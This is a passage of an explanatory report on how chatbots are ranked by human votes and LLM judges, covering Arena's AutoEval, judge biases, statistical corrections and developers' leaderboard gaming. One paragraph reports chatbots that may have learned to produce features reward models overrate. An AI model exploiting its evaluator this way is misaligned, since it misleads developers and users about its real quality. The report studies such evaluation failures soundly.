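3. The reward model scores both answers and converts the difference into a probability, which serves as a vote.
4. Arena combines these votes with human votes on other chatbots and calculates an Arena score in the usual way.

The third step uses the same type of formula as the Bradley-Terry model to turn the two scores into a fractional vote, which can record a slight preference, unlike a human vote. If the new chatbot's answer scores 2.0 and its opponent's scores 1.6, the new chatbot receives 1 / (1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60% of a vote.

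Arena can give a new chatbot its AutoEval score in under an hour. The company says its reward model for text predicts human preferences 8–10% more accurately than leading LLM judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. This is plausible because the reward model was trained on votes by Arena's own users, whereas the LLM judges had to predict those votes from general training.

To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on data through April 2026 and used it to rate every model released on the site after that. The rank correlation between these ratings and the live results was above 0.98, and most AutoEval scores fell within the live scores' confidence intervals. This is a better test of the reward model than predicting votes from the training period, because it includes models that were not in its training data.

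Arena also used more than 40 models to test how often AutoEval chose the stronger of two. It was right over 90% of the time when their live scores differed by more than 10 points, and always right when they differed by more than 15. Arena adds that even live voting cannot distinguish models within 5 points of each other. If the 90% figure covers all pairs more than 10 points apart, all the errors were among pairs 10 to 15 points apart, so accuracy for those pairs was lower than the overall figure.

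These are Arena's own tests, and the company has an interest in selling fast evaluations. The tests also cover only a few months after the end of the training data. Arena acknowledges that the reward model needs regular retraining because users' expectations change and differences between models become subtler as models improve. The published results support using AutoEval to shortlist models, as Arena suggests, but not to decide which of two leading models is better when they are only a few points apart.

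### Why a high correlation can hide poor judgments

The figures of 0.98 for AlpacaEval and AutoEval are impressive, but they are compatible with getting the best models in the wrong order. The usual measure, Spearman's rank correlation, is calculated as

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's rank according to the judge and its rank according to voters. This form of the equation assumes that there are no tied ranks.

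Suppose a judge ranks 20 models in the same order as voters do, except that it reverses the top four, so the voters' favourite comes fourth. The differences in rank for those four are 3, 1, −1 and −3, and their squares add up to 20. The correlation is 1 − 120/7,980, or 0.985. With 38 models, as in the AlpacaEval study, a judge could reverse the top eight and still have a correlation of 0.98.

Including weak models makes a high correlation easier to achieve, since almost any judge will rank them below strong ones. AlpacaEval's correlation with Arena was 0.98 over the 38 models its designers used, but 0.919 over the 20 leading models in the Arena-Hard study. The Arena-Hard study also used a different version of Arena's ranking, which may explain part of the drop. Someone choosing among the top five models needs the correlation for those five, or preferably the percentage of closely matched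 pairs that the judge puts in the right order.

A judge can also rank models correctly even if it often disagrees with people about individual answers. Suppose that voters prefer model A to model B on 60% of prompts, and that a judge picks A at random 60% of the time without reading the answers. The judge agrees with the voters on only 52% of prompts (both pick A on 36% and both pick B on 16%). Yet after 500 prompts, its estimate of A's win rate will usually be within about four percentage points of 60%, so it will almost certainly rank A above B.

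Real judges do read the answers, but averaging helps them in the same way, because their errors largely cancel out if they favour each model equally often. *JudgeBench* (2024), a benchmark for testing judges, illustrates the gap between judging individual pairs of answers and ranking models. Arena-Hard's judging prompt, used with GPT-4o, scored only 56.57% overall on JudgeBench's difficult pairs, and between 50.65% and 75% on the four types of question. The same prompt with GPT-4 Turbo had produced a ranking close to Arena's.

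A judge that usually agrees with human voters can still rank two models in the wrong order if its errors all favour the same one. Suppose voters choose model A over model B in 48 of 100 battles, and the judge agrees with them in 95. If its five errors all favour A, it will give A 53 wins and wrongly rank it first. This is a concern when a model judges its own responses against a competitor's, because Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges choose their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

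The right test therefore depends on how someone plans to use the judge. A developer narrowing 40 versions down to five needs a good overall ranking and can accept many wrong verdicts. But if the developer uses the judge to select individual answers for training, those verdicts need to be right, because the model will learn from each of them.

### What votes cannot validate

Designers of judge-based benchmarks usually count a judge as accurate when it agrees with human votes. LMSYS treats Arena's scores as "ground truth" when evaluating Arena-Hard, and *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) does the same when testing panels of several judges. Dubois and colleagues call Arena a "silver standard" and warn that its voters may focus on surface features instead of qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

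Validating a judge against Arena's votes is reasonable if the aim is to predict Arena's ranking cheaply. It becomes circular if someone then cites the judge's agreement with Arena as evidence that either measures helpfulness. A judge validated only against votes will tend to repeat the voters' mistakes. If most voters miss a legal mistake in a tenant's letter, a judge that also misses it will score better in validation than one that catches it.

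If an LLM judge gave the same verdicts as the Arena team's fact-checking experts, it would disagree with users as often as those experts did. A designer who chose judges by how often they agreed with user votes could reject it in favour of one that made the same mistakes as users.

AutoEval is the clearest example of a score that depends on Arena's votes, because Arena trains its reward model to predict them. If AutoEval and live voting both rank a chatbot first, the agreement shows that the reward model predicted the votes correctly, but it is not independent evidence that the chatbot is more helpful. Agreement among Arena, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard is also weaker evidence than agreement among three separate studies would be, because Arena's votes helped validate the other two.

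Style control, which adjusts rankings for length and formatting, removes part of this problem. Arena-Hard still agreed closely with Arena after both rankings were adjusted, so a shared preference for long, heavily formatted answers cannot explain all of the agreement. But the adjustment does not remove errors unrelated to style, such as believing a confident but false statement.

Checking Arena's rankings independently requires a standard that does not come from its votes, such as a verified answer or an expert's criteria. In HealthBench, physicians decide what a good answer should contain. Physicians can also be wrong, and OpenAI's check of the grader against doctors would not reveal mistakes that the doctors shared. But their mistakes are likely to differ from those of Arena's voters. If HealthBench and Arena ranked chatbots similarly on health questions, that would be stronger evidence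 that the top-ranked chatbots give helpful answers than agreement between Arena and a model trained on its votes.

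## Where language-model judges go wrong and how they are corrected

The percentage of verdicts on which an LLM judge agrees with people can overstate the judge's quality, because some of that agreement would occur by chance. It also doesn't show why the judge chose an answer. Researchers therefore correct agreement for chance and test judges for specific errors, such as favouring whichever answer comes first. Some of these errors are easy to correct, but others remain no matter how many answers the judge reads.

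### Agreement beyond guessing

The usual measure of chance-corrected agreement is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs and chance agreement is 50%, kappa is 0.30/0.50, or 0.6, which is 60% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. But if the judge and the people each chose the same chatbot in 90% of pairs, they would agree on 82% of pairs by chance. The same 80% agreement would then give a kappa of −0.11, slightly worse than chance.

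Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine developers, including leading models released by April 2026. They collected about 541,000 judgments on three benchmarks: 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench that human experts had judged, 350 pairs from JudgeBench in which one answer is objectively correct, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench of a preferred and a rejected answer. The table shows six of the judges, with each one's rank among the 21 in brackets.

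| Judge | MT-Bench, raw agreement | MT-Bench, kappa | JudgeBench, kappa | RewardBench, kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 (1) | 0.841 (2) | 0.898 (1) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 (2) | 0.875 (1) | 0.879 (4) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 0.283 (20) | 0.769 (17) |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 (8) | 0.309 (18) | 0.745 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 0.715 (5) | 0.834 (10) |
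| GPT-5.4-mini | 78.8% | 0.376 (21) | 0.372 (16) | 0.798 (15) |

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points below its raw agreement, counting a kappa of 0.49 as 49 points. Correcting for chance explains only part of this gap. MT-Bench allows three verdicts (either answer wins, or they tie), so guessing would be right about a third of the time. At that rate, Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement of 84.8% would give a kappa of 0.77, but its reported kappa is 0.49. The raw percentages leave out comparisons that people marked as ties, which the kappas apparently include.

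If raters would agree a third of the time by guessing, a kappa of 0.49 corresponds to about 66% agreement. Zheng and colleagues found the same rate of agreement between GPT-4 and human raters in 2023, with ties included. Their human raters agreed with each other 63% of the time, a kappa of about 0.45 by the same method. The judges' moderate kappas on MT-Bench therefore reflect disagreement among people as well as mistakes by the judges.

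The ranking of judges depended heavily on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B fell 15 places, from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). Part of this change in rank is noise, because neighbouring judges on MT-Bench differed in kappa by less than 0.01 on average. But some judges with similar scores on MT-Bench differed widely on JudgeBench. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all had a kappa between 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench, but scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 respectively on JudgeBench.

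A judge that predicts people's preferences well can therefore be poor at recognising a correct answer. The best judges now do both much better than GPT-4o did, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct answer in 95.6% of JudgeBench pairs. Norman and colleagues turned off or limited the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so judges that reason before answering may score differently.

### Position

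To measure position bias, Norman and colleagues showed each judge every pair of answers in both orders and scored its bias by how far its choices departed from an even split between positions. Scores on MT-Bench ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.125, so models from the same developer could differ widely.

Qwen and Gemini 2.5 Flash were also the two most repeatable judges, scoring 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1 for reliability when the researchers ran the same comparisons several times. A judge can be repeatable and still biased, since one that always chose the first answer would repeat itself perfectly. The researchers had also set the models to answer with as little randomness as possible, which makes repeated results more alike.

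The bias scores may exaggerate the problem. Norman and colleagues define the score as the distance between one position's win rate and 50%, so Qwen's score would mean that one position won about 69% of the time. But Qwen changed its verdict on only 18.9% of pairs when the order changed. Without ties, that would give the favoured position at most 59% of the wins. Even this smaller bias could decide which of two similar chatbots ranks higher if the benchmark always showed them in the same order.

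Judges were usually more sensitive to the order of the answers when the pairs were difficult. When the order was swapped, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. For GPT-4o-mini, the figure rose from 12.7% to 38.0%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were exceptions, changing their verdicts slightly less often on JudgeBench.

### Length

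Early LLM judges strongly favoured longer answers. Norman and colleagues cite 2023 work that attributed 20–40% of the variance to length. In the AlpacaEval experiment described earlier, asking a model for more detail raised its win rate from 50% to 64.3%.

In the newer study, by contrast, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Norman and colleagues conclude that length is now a much smaller practical problem, but they limit this conclusion to the setting they tested, which was MT-Bench in English with one set of judging instructions and one definition of length bias. A judge that reads essays, or is told to reward detail, could behave differently.

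As with human votes, a correlation between answer length and the judge's verdicts doesn't show whether the judge prefers useful detail or padding. A more direct test is to lengthen an answer without adding information and see whether the verdict changes.

The same difficulty affects corrections for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) compares data in which length is a sign of quality with data in which it is not. In a set of machine-written summaries, length correlated with people's quality scores at 0.79, and correcting for length made the best summaries harder to find. In another set, with seven answers to each prompt, the share of the top two answers that the method found fell from 58% to 52% after the correction. The correction helped only where the human verdicts did not favor the same presentation as the judge's. A designer therefore needs some human verdicts before deciding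 whether to correct for length.

### A judge's own answers

Self-preference is harder to test, because a judge that favours its own answers may be right. Benchmarks often use one of the strongest available models as the judge, and a strong model usually writes good answers. The title of *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) refers to this objection. Arena found that LLM judges choose their own answers 70% more often than people do, but this is not conclusive evidence of bias, since the judges might detect merits that voters miss.

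One way to separate bias from quality is to compare the judge's scores with trusted scores for the same answers. Suppose a judge gives its own answer 8 out of 10 and a rival's answer 6, while trusted raters give them 7 and 6. One point of the judge's two-point gap is a real difference in quality, and the other is self-preference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) measures bias this way, as the judge's score for its own answer minus the trusted score. The result depends on the trusted scores, which must come from a source more reliable than the judge.

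*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) applies a similar test to medical answers, but compares each judge's ranking of its own answer with that of a panel of outside judges. If a model ranks its own answer first and the panel ranks it third on average, the gap is two places. Because both rank the same answer, its quality cannot explain the gap. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did, even after the researchers allowed for the order of the answers and for how generous each judge was in general. The panel may have misjudged some answers, but it is unlikely to have underrated every judge's work by chance.

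The judges favoured their own answers even when the answers were anonymous. Showing the names reduced this preference by about 8%, although the researchers had expected it to grow. They suggest that the judges prefer their own kind of output without needing to recognise it as theirs. If so, anonymity offers little protection against this bias, although it does protect against brand loyalty among Arena's human voters.

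### Answers from related models

Judges could also favour models that share their training data. Developers often train new models on text written by an existing model, and the new models may pick up its style. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work which found that judges favour closely related models for this reason. The panel test can detect this too. If a judge ranks related models higher than judges from unrelated families do, shared training is a likely cause.

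Zhu and colleagues studied a related problem in reward models. They had five reward models score chatbots' answers to AlpacaEval's 805 questions and compared the results with Arena scores. The two generally agreed, but the reward models overrated some chatbots, including Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, a version of Google's small Gemma 2 model. It sometimes scored higher than chatbots that were much stronger on Arena. The overrated chatbots had all been trained on preference data, so they may have learned to produce the features that reward models score highly.

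To correct this, the researchers used Arena scores to work out how often Gemma should beat GPT-4o-mini. They then shifted all of Gemma's reward scores by the same amount so that its win rate matched that figure, and retrained the reward model on the adjusted results. The Skywork reward model improved from 69.9 to 71.5 on RM-Bench, a separate test of whether reward models pick the better answer. Its score on the chat questions rose by 5.2 points. The reward model that had been least biased towards Gemma did not improve.

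Because RM-Bench does not use Arena's votes, these gains suggest that Zhu and colleagues removed a real error. But the method depends on Arena's ranking being right. If voters underrate a chatbot because its answers are plain, the adjustment will make the reward model underrate it too.

### Cycles

A judge can also contradict itself across three answers, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Researchers can test for this by showing the judge all three pairs for the same prompt. Each pair can go either way, so there are eight possible sets of verdicts, two of which are cycles. A judge that guessed would therefore produce a cycle a quarter of the time.

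Position bias alone can cause cycles. If a judge always chooses the first answer and receives the pairs as A–B, B–C and C–A, it will choose A over B, B over C and C over A. Swapping the order exposes these cases. A judge may also create cycles by focusing on different qualities in different pairs, such as accuracy when one answer contains an obvious mistake and tone when both are correct. Those cycles can remain whichever answer comes first.

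Cycles matter most when a benchmark compares every chatbot with the same baseline, as AlpacaEval does. Chatbot A might beat the baseline more often than chatbot C, yet lose to C when the judge compares them directly. The ranking would place A above C, and a different baseline might reverse the order. Grading answers one at a time avoids cycles on any single prompt because scores can always be ranked, but the judge might have chosen differently if it had seen the answers side by side.

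### Changes that a judge should notice

Most tests of bias alter something irrelevant, such as the order of the answers, and check whether the verdict stays the same. A judge could pass all of them by giving every answer the same grade. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added the opposite test, in which a small edit changes the meaning and the verdict should change too.

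The researchers used scientific claims and asked whether each one went further than its evidence. Some edits widened what a claim covered, some made it more certain, and others changed only its formatting, tone or word order. Three people reviewed all 478 edits without knowing which sentence was the original. The researchers kept 246 edits that most reviewers said strengthened the claim and 96 that most said did not.

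Seven LLM judges then graded the sentences. The researchers used a cut-off to turn each judge's grades into verdicts, set so that at least 90% of that judge's verdicts stayed the same after the harmless edits. The table gives the average results. The examples are invented, and all alter the sentence "In this trial, the drug may have reduced pain in some adults with arthritis."

| Edit | Example | Verdicts that changed |
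|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantity | "some adults" becomes "all adults" | 44.5% |
| New field | "arthritis" becomes "arthritis or back injuries" | 44.5% |
| Conditions removed | "In this trial" disappears | 37.9% |
| One result made general | "may have reduced" becomes "may reduce" | 35.8% |
| Wider population | "adults" becomes "people" | 29.9% |
| Emphasis added | "reduced" becomes "substantially reduced" | 23.5% |
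| Caution removed | "may have reduced" becomes "reduced" | 21.0% |
| Different word order (harmless) | "In this trial" moves to the end | 8.4% |

Overall, the judges' verdicts stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the meaningful ones. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, detected 56.1% of the meaningful edits, and the worst, Llama 4 Scout, detected 9.3%. All seven were better at detecting when a claim had been broadened than when it had been made more certain.

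The 94.5% is partly a result of the cut-off, which the researchers chose to keep verdicts stable. The more important result is how few real changes the judges noticed at that level of stability. With a looser cut-off, they would notice more real changes but also react to more harmless edits. None of the seven judges was a flagship model, and judging one claim against its evidence is a narrower task than comparing two chatbots' answers. The researchers also claim in the abstract that asking for accuracy affects the two kinds of meaningful edit in opposite ways, but they acknowledge later that they did not measure this.

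The weakness still matters for chatbots because many of their mistakes take this form. In the tenant's case, the short answer says that landlords "generally" cannot charge for ordinary wear. Without that word, the answer could overstate her legal protection. A judge that overlooked the difference would miss one of the main reasons to prefer the short answer, and these judges detected changes to hedges least often.

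Chen and colleagues also suggest why ordinary validation can miss the problem. Their simple predictors, which used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting, matched 67.4% of MT-Bench's human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. An LLM judge that matches 85% of those votes is therefore only about halfway between a rule that ignores content and perfect agreement.

The researchers could not tell whether this reflects a flaw in MT-Bench or a real preference for longer answers among its voters. Either way, the tiny correlations with length in the 21-judge study are surprising, because if length helps predict the votes, the verdicts of a judge that matches most of them should also correlate somewhat with length.

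Removing one surface feature does not guarantee a fair test either. RewardBench was designed so that length would not give away the preferred answer, but it overcorrected, and choosing the shorter answer was right for 59.7% of pairs. RM-Bench avoids this better by including each answer in three styles and comparing every combination, and surface features predicted only 54.7% of its labels.

### Swaps, panels, references and rubrics

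The simplest correction is to have the judge compare the answers in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, as MT-Bench does. Norman and colleagues cite a study in which a correction based on swapping raised judges' consistency from about 60% to 85%. Swapping doubles the number of judgments and gives less information about close pairs, where contradictions are most common. It also doesn't correct errors that occur in both orders, as they usually do when a judge overlooks a missing hedge.

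Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right 89.6% of the time. If all three make the same errors, the majority will still be right only 80% of the time, and the extra judges will only add cost. Judges from different developers are more likely to disagree about their own answers, so a mixed panel is a sensible protection against self-preference.

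However, a mixed panel cannot correct a score that counts the wrong thing. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations*, Rodrigues (2026) re-examined his own study of AI agents that planned trips together. One agent had the wrong destination, and an LLM judge flagged any output that contained a statement contradicting the facts. An agent that pointed out a teammate's mistake had to mention the wrong city, so the judge counted that as an error too. Under this scoring, sharing every agent's messages appeared to raise the error rate from 28.9% to 55.4%.

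Rodrigues then had judges from three vendors label the same outputs with a new prompt, which separated wrong facts that an agent stated as its own view from those it attributed to someone else. When he counted every mention of a wrong fact, as the original judge had done, he found an increase of 20 percentage points, most of the original increase. The difference was −2 points, which could be chance, when he counted only those stated as the agent's own view. People have not yet checked the labels, and scoring factual errors is a different task from choosing between answers. Still, the apparent increase seems to have come from counting every mention as an error, which adding more judges would not have fixed.

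Giving the judge a reference answer reduces a different kind of error. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, it made GPT-4 much less likely to accept wrong answers to maths problems. Reference answers are most useful when they come from a reliable source and the question has one correct answer. For the tenant's question, a reference answer written by a lawyer could help GPT-4 check a chatbot's legal claims, but GPT-4 might also mark down a good answer for taking a different approach.

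Rubrics allow for different approaches, but a judge's biases can still affect whether it decides that an answer meets each criterion. *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, the medical study described above, found that judges favoured their own answers even with a rubric. Removing the rubric did not weaken this preference, so the rubric was not the cause. A rubric also cannot help with anything it leaves out. If no criterion mentions overconfidence, a judge can follow the rubric perfectly and still reward the tenant's letter.

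### Correcting a score with a human sample

A different approach accepts that the judge makes errors and measures them. Suppose an LLM judge compares a new chatbot with an older one on 10,000 prompts and gives the new one 62% of the wins. People then judge a random sample of 400 of these prompts. On the sample, the judge gives the new chatbot 63% of the wins, but people give it only 55%. The judge is too generous by eight points, so the corrected estimate is

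62% − (63% − 55%) = 54%

The uncorrected figure would put the new chatbot 85 points ahead of the old one on Arena's scale, a clear improvement. The corrected figure would put it about 28 points ahead, and even that lead is uncertain. If the judge and the people disagreed on 80 of the 400 prompts, the margin of error is about 4.4 percentage points either way, so the new chatbot might be no better than the old one.

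The 10,000 machine judgments add little precision here. The 400 human judgments alone would give an estimate of 55% with a margin of error of 4.9 points. Adding the machine judgments reduces the margin to 4.4 points, about as much as 90 more human judgments would. The gain is small because the judge's average error, which the correction removes, is itself estimated from only 400 prompts.

A more detailed correction treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. Suppose people preferred the new chatbot on 220 of the 400 prompts, and the judge agreed on 196 of these, or 89.1%. On the 180 prompts where people preferred the old chatbot, the judge chose the new one 56 times, or 31.1%. If *p* is the new chatbot's true win rate, the judge should give it a win rate of 0.891*p* + 0.311(1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 62% gives a *p* of about 53%, close to the simpler estimate.

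*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two error rates into a statistical model, with an extension for judges that are more accurate on some kinds of answer than on others. Without the extension, a single correction can be wrong for part of the data, since a judge might score answers eight points too high overall but fifteen points too high on legal questions. The error can also differ between chatbots, especially if one of them is the judge itself, so a correction for one chatbot may be wrong for another. Ranking 20 chatbots could therefore require 20 samples of human judgments, one for each chatbot.

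Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no such correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. A developer that would need 400 human labels without a judge would still need at least 200 with one. When such a judge disagrees with the model, the judge is at least as likely as the model to be wrong, so the judge's verdict provides little information about the model's accuracy.

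This is the usual situation for a new leading model, because no better model exists to judge it. In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings even smaller than the theoretical limit. The limit does not apply when a strong model judges a much weaker one, so a judge can save more work when evaluating a small, cheap chatbot than when deciding which of the top models is best.

All these corrections bring the judge's score closer to the verdicts of the people in the sample, so they also reproduce those people's mistakes, even where the judge was right.

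### What to report about a judge

Readers can assess these problems only if they know how a benchmark's designers built and tested the judge. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard set of 45 questions, divided among five "cards", for anyone who uses an LLM as a judge. The table gives examples of what the cards would require from a benchmark that includes the tenant's question.

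| Card | Questions | Examples of what to report |
|---|---|---|
| Context | 9 | Where the prompts came from, who will use the results, and the risks of bad legal advice |
| Evaluation criteria | 9 | What "helpful" means, who chose the criteria, and what they leave out |
| Prototyping | 9 | Which judges and prompts the designers tried, whether they included difficult cases, and when they stopped making changes |
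| Pipeline | 10 | The judge's exact version, date of access, settings, full prompt, cost and scoring method |
| Evaluation | 8 | How the designers checked the scores, results for separate groups of prompts, and the harm that wrong scores could cause |

Statistical correction cannot fix a judge if its designers haven't decided what "helpful" means. For a tenant trying to recover her deposit, a helpful answer could be one she likes or one that gets the deposit back. Until the designers choose, they cannot know which human verdicts to correct the judge towards. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend defining "helpful" before choosing the judge, so that designers do not end up measuring whatever an LLM can easily grade.

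The prototyping card is for recording failed attempts as well as the final version. A designer who tries 30 prompts and publishes only the one whose ratings best match people's will probably overstate how well it works on new data. The pipeline card matters because companies can update or withdraw a model without notice, and a judge described only as "ChatGPT" is impossible to reproduce.

The cards set no pass mark. Chehbouni and colleagues argue that the accuracy a judge needs depends on the task. Their paper's main text reports no test of whether the cards produce better judges. Norman and colleagues recommend a more specific minimum: reporting kappa, swapping the order of the answers, repeating the judgments at least three times, and using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. They also advise checking for position bias whenever a judge's verdicts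 appear highly repeatable.

These checks would have caught the repeatable but biased judges in the 21-judge study, although they do not include edits that change an answer's meaning. A designer could add such edits at modest cost by altering a few hundred answers and having people confirm which changes matter. The results would apply only to the judge, prompt and task tested. Chehbouni and colleagues warn against assuming that a judge validated in one setting will work in another, so designers need to rerun the tests when they replace a benchmark's judge or add a new kind of question.

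## What happens when developers compete on the score

AI developers use Arena rankings to promote their models, so they have a reason to raise their scores in any way Arena's rules allow. A developer can build a chatbot that people like more, but it can also test many versions and publish only the best score, or train its chatbot on the kinds of questions Arena's visitors ask. This creates the danger described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

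### The best of 27 equal variants

Suppose a developer has 27 variants of a chatbot, and each has a true Arena score of 1,400. With about 1,200 votes per variant, each estimated score has a standard error of 10 points, so about two-thirds of the estimates fall within 10 points of 1,400. Some variants score higher by luck and others lower. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the best of the 27 estimates will on average be

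1,400 + 2.0 × 10 = 1,420

The multiplier of 2.0 is the average of the largest of 27 random draws from a standard normal distribution. The multiplier is 0.56 for two variants, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty, so the first few variants add the most. A developer that tests 27 variants and publishes only the best score therefore gains about 20 points without improving anything. In the late-2026 leaderboard shown earlier, 19 points separated first place from fourth.

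New votes gradually remove this advantage because they reflect the chosen variant's true strength. If Arena combines the 1,200 private votes with 2,000 new ones, the expected error falls from 20 points to 7.5. After 20,000 new votes, it is about one point. If Arena discarded the private votes, the expected error would be zero immediately, but the score would be less precise at first.

In practice, variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points as well, the highest estimated score will be about 28 points above the average variant's true score. About half of that lead will be real and half luck. Private testing can therefore help a developer find a better chatbot but also exaggerate how much better it is.

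### Private testing on Arena

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues examined how far developers were doing this. They combined data from several sources, covering 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find unreleased models, they collected about 5,800 battles from the site in early 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had trained them.

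The researchers identified 27 private variants from Meta and ten from Google on the main leaderboard. Meta tested all of its variants in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. A separate leaderboard for models that interpret images had another 16 Meta variants. They found no private models from academic laboratories. Their method is approximate, because a model can be wrong about its developer or decline to answer. One model usually withheld its identity but named Amazon in three responses.

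The version of the abstract published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS attributes the 27 variants to "one provider" instead of naming Meta.

The researchers could not see the variants' private scores, so they used a simulation to estimate the benefit of selection. Their summary reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text reports about 50 points from testing 20. The two figures cannot come from the same simulation, since testing more variants should increase the gain. By the calculation above, the variants' measured scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first figure and about 27 to produce the second.

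LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. The company's own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink towards zero as new votes arrived. The simple calculation gives about 14 points for 50 equal variants with 3,000 votes each, so the company's estimate is plausible if most of the variation is luck. But 11 points is more than the leader's margin over the runner-up in November 2026.

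Singh and colleagues also ran a test on Arena itself. In March 2025 they submitted the same small Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

LMArena replied, correctly, that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. With intervals of about 20 points on either side, two estimates of the same model's score would differ by about 12 points on average. But a developer can exploit that noise by publishing the higher score. The 38-point gap between the larger models is less likely to be due to chance alone and may partly reflect a real difference in quality.

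The two sides also disagreed about whether Arena favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues say that private testing of many variants was an unstated policy that benefited a few developers. LMArena answered that it had published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It said that large companies tested more models because they built more, and that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues, however, say that Cohere had never tested private variants before January 2025, and that they themselves submitted private variants for their experiments.

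LMArena also promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, which suggests that its earlier policy disclosed private testing but did not make this clear. A smaller developer could have known about private testing without realising that it could enter ten versions at once.

Singh and colleagues found that LMArena removed private battles from the vote data it released, so outsiders could not have used that data to discover the extent of this testing. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* states that anyone can audit the leaderboard using public data, but an auditor could recalculate the published scores without learning how many unpublished ones a developer had seen.

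### Llama 4 Maverick

A developer can also have one model ranked and release another, which is a different problem from selection. On 5 April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for anyone to download. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) advertised an Arena score of 1,417 but attributed it to "an experimental chat version". According to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, that version had reached second place on Arena.

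heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers soon noticed the ranked version was not the one they could download. Interconnects' *Llama 4* describes widespread comments that Maverick behaved very differently on Arena than elsewhere, even when users followed Meta's recommended setup. It calls Meta's failure to release the version behind its main marketing claim a slight to the people who use its models.

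Three days after the launch, Arena responded in a statement that Willison reproduced. It said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 battles involving the experimental version, added the downloadable version to the site, and promised to update its rules.

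By 12 April, the downloadable Maverick ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The gap between second and 32nd place shows that the advertised score was a poor guide to the model people could download, but it probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder notes that scores were often very close, and that the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above Anthropic's widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two ranks also belong to different models, so they do not show how much Meta benefited from luck by testing 27 variants.

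Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was criticising the company as he left, but Meta's own announcement supports him on this point. It disclosed that the score came from an experimental version, although a reader could easily assume that the score applied to the model available for download.

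### Who receives Arena's questions

A developer that tests models on Arena receives questions and feedback as well as a score. Singh and colleagues used each developer's share of battles to estimate its share of this data. By their estimate, OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while all 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, received 29.7% combined. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%.

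LMArena said the researchers had undercounted open models, which had 40.9% of battles in its own statistics. The disagreement is mostly about which models to count. The researchers' two groups of open models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. Those 124 models would average about 0.31% of the data each, while the 119 proprietary models average 0.52%. Proprietary developers did receive more data per model, but the difference is much smaller than the one between Google and one small laboratory.

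Several of Arena's practices contributed to the difference. Developers with more private variants collected more questions, and Arena also showed some models much more often than others. On their busiest days, individual models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of battles, while the highest figure for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Some daily samples contained little more than 100 battles, so the exact maximums are unreliable, but chance cannot explain a tenfold gap. LMArena said it showed the best models more often, regardless of developer, to make the site more useful to visitors.

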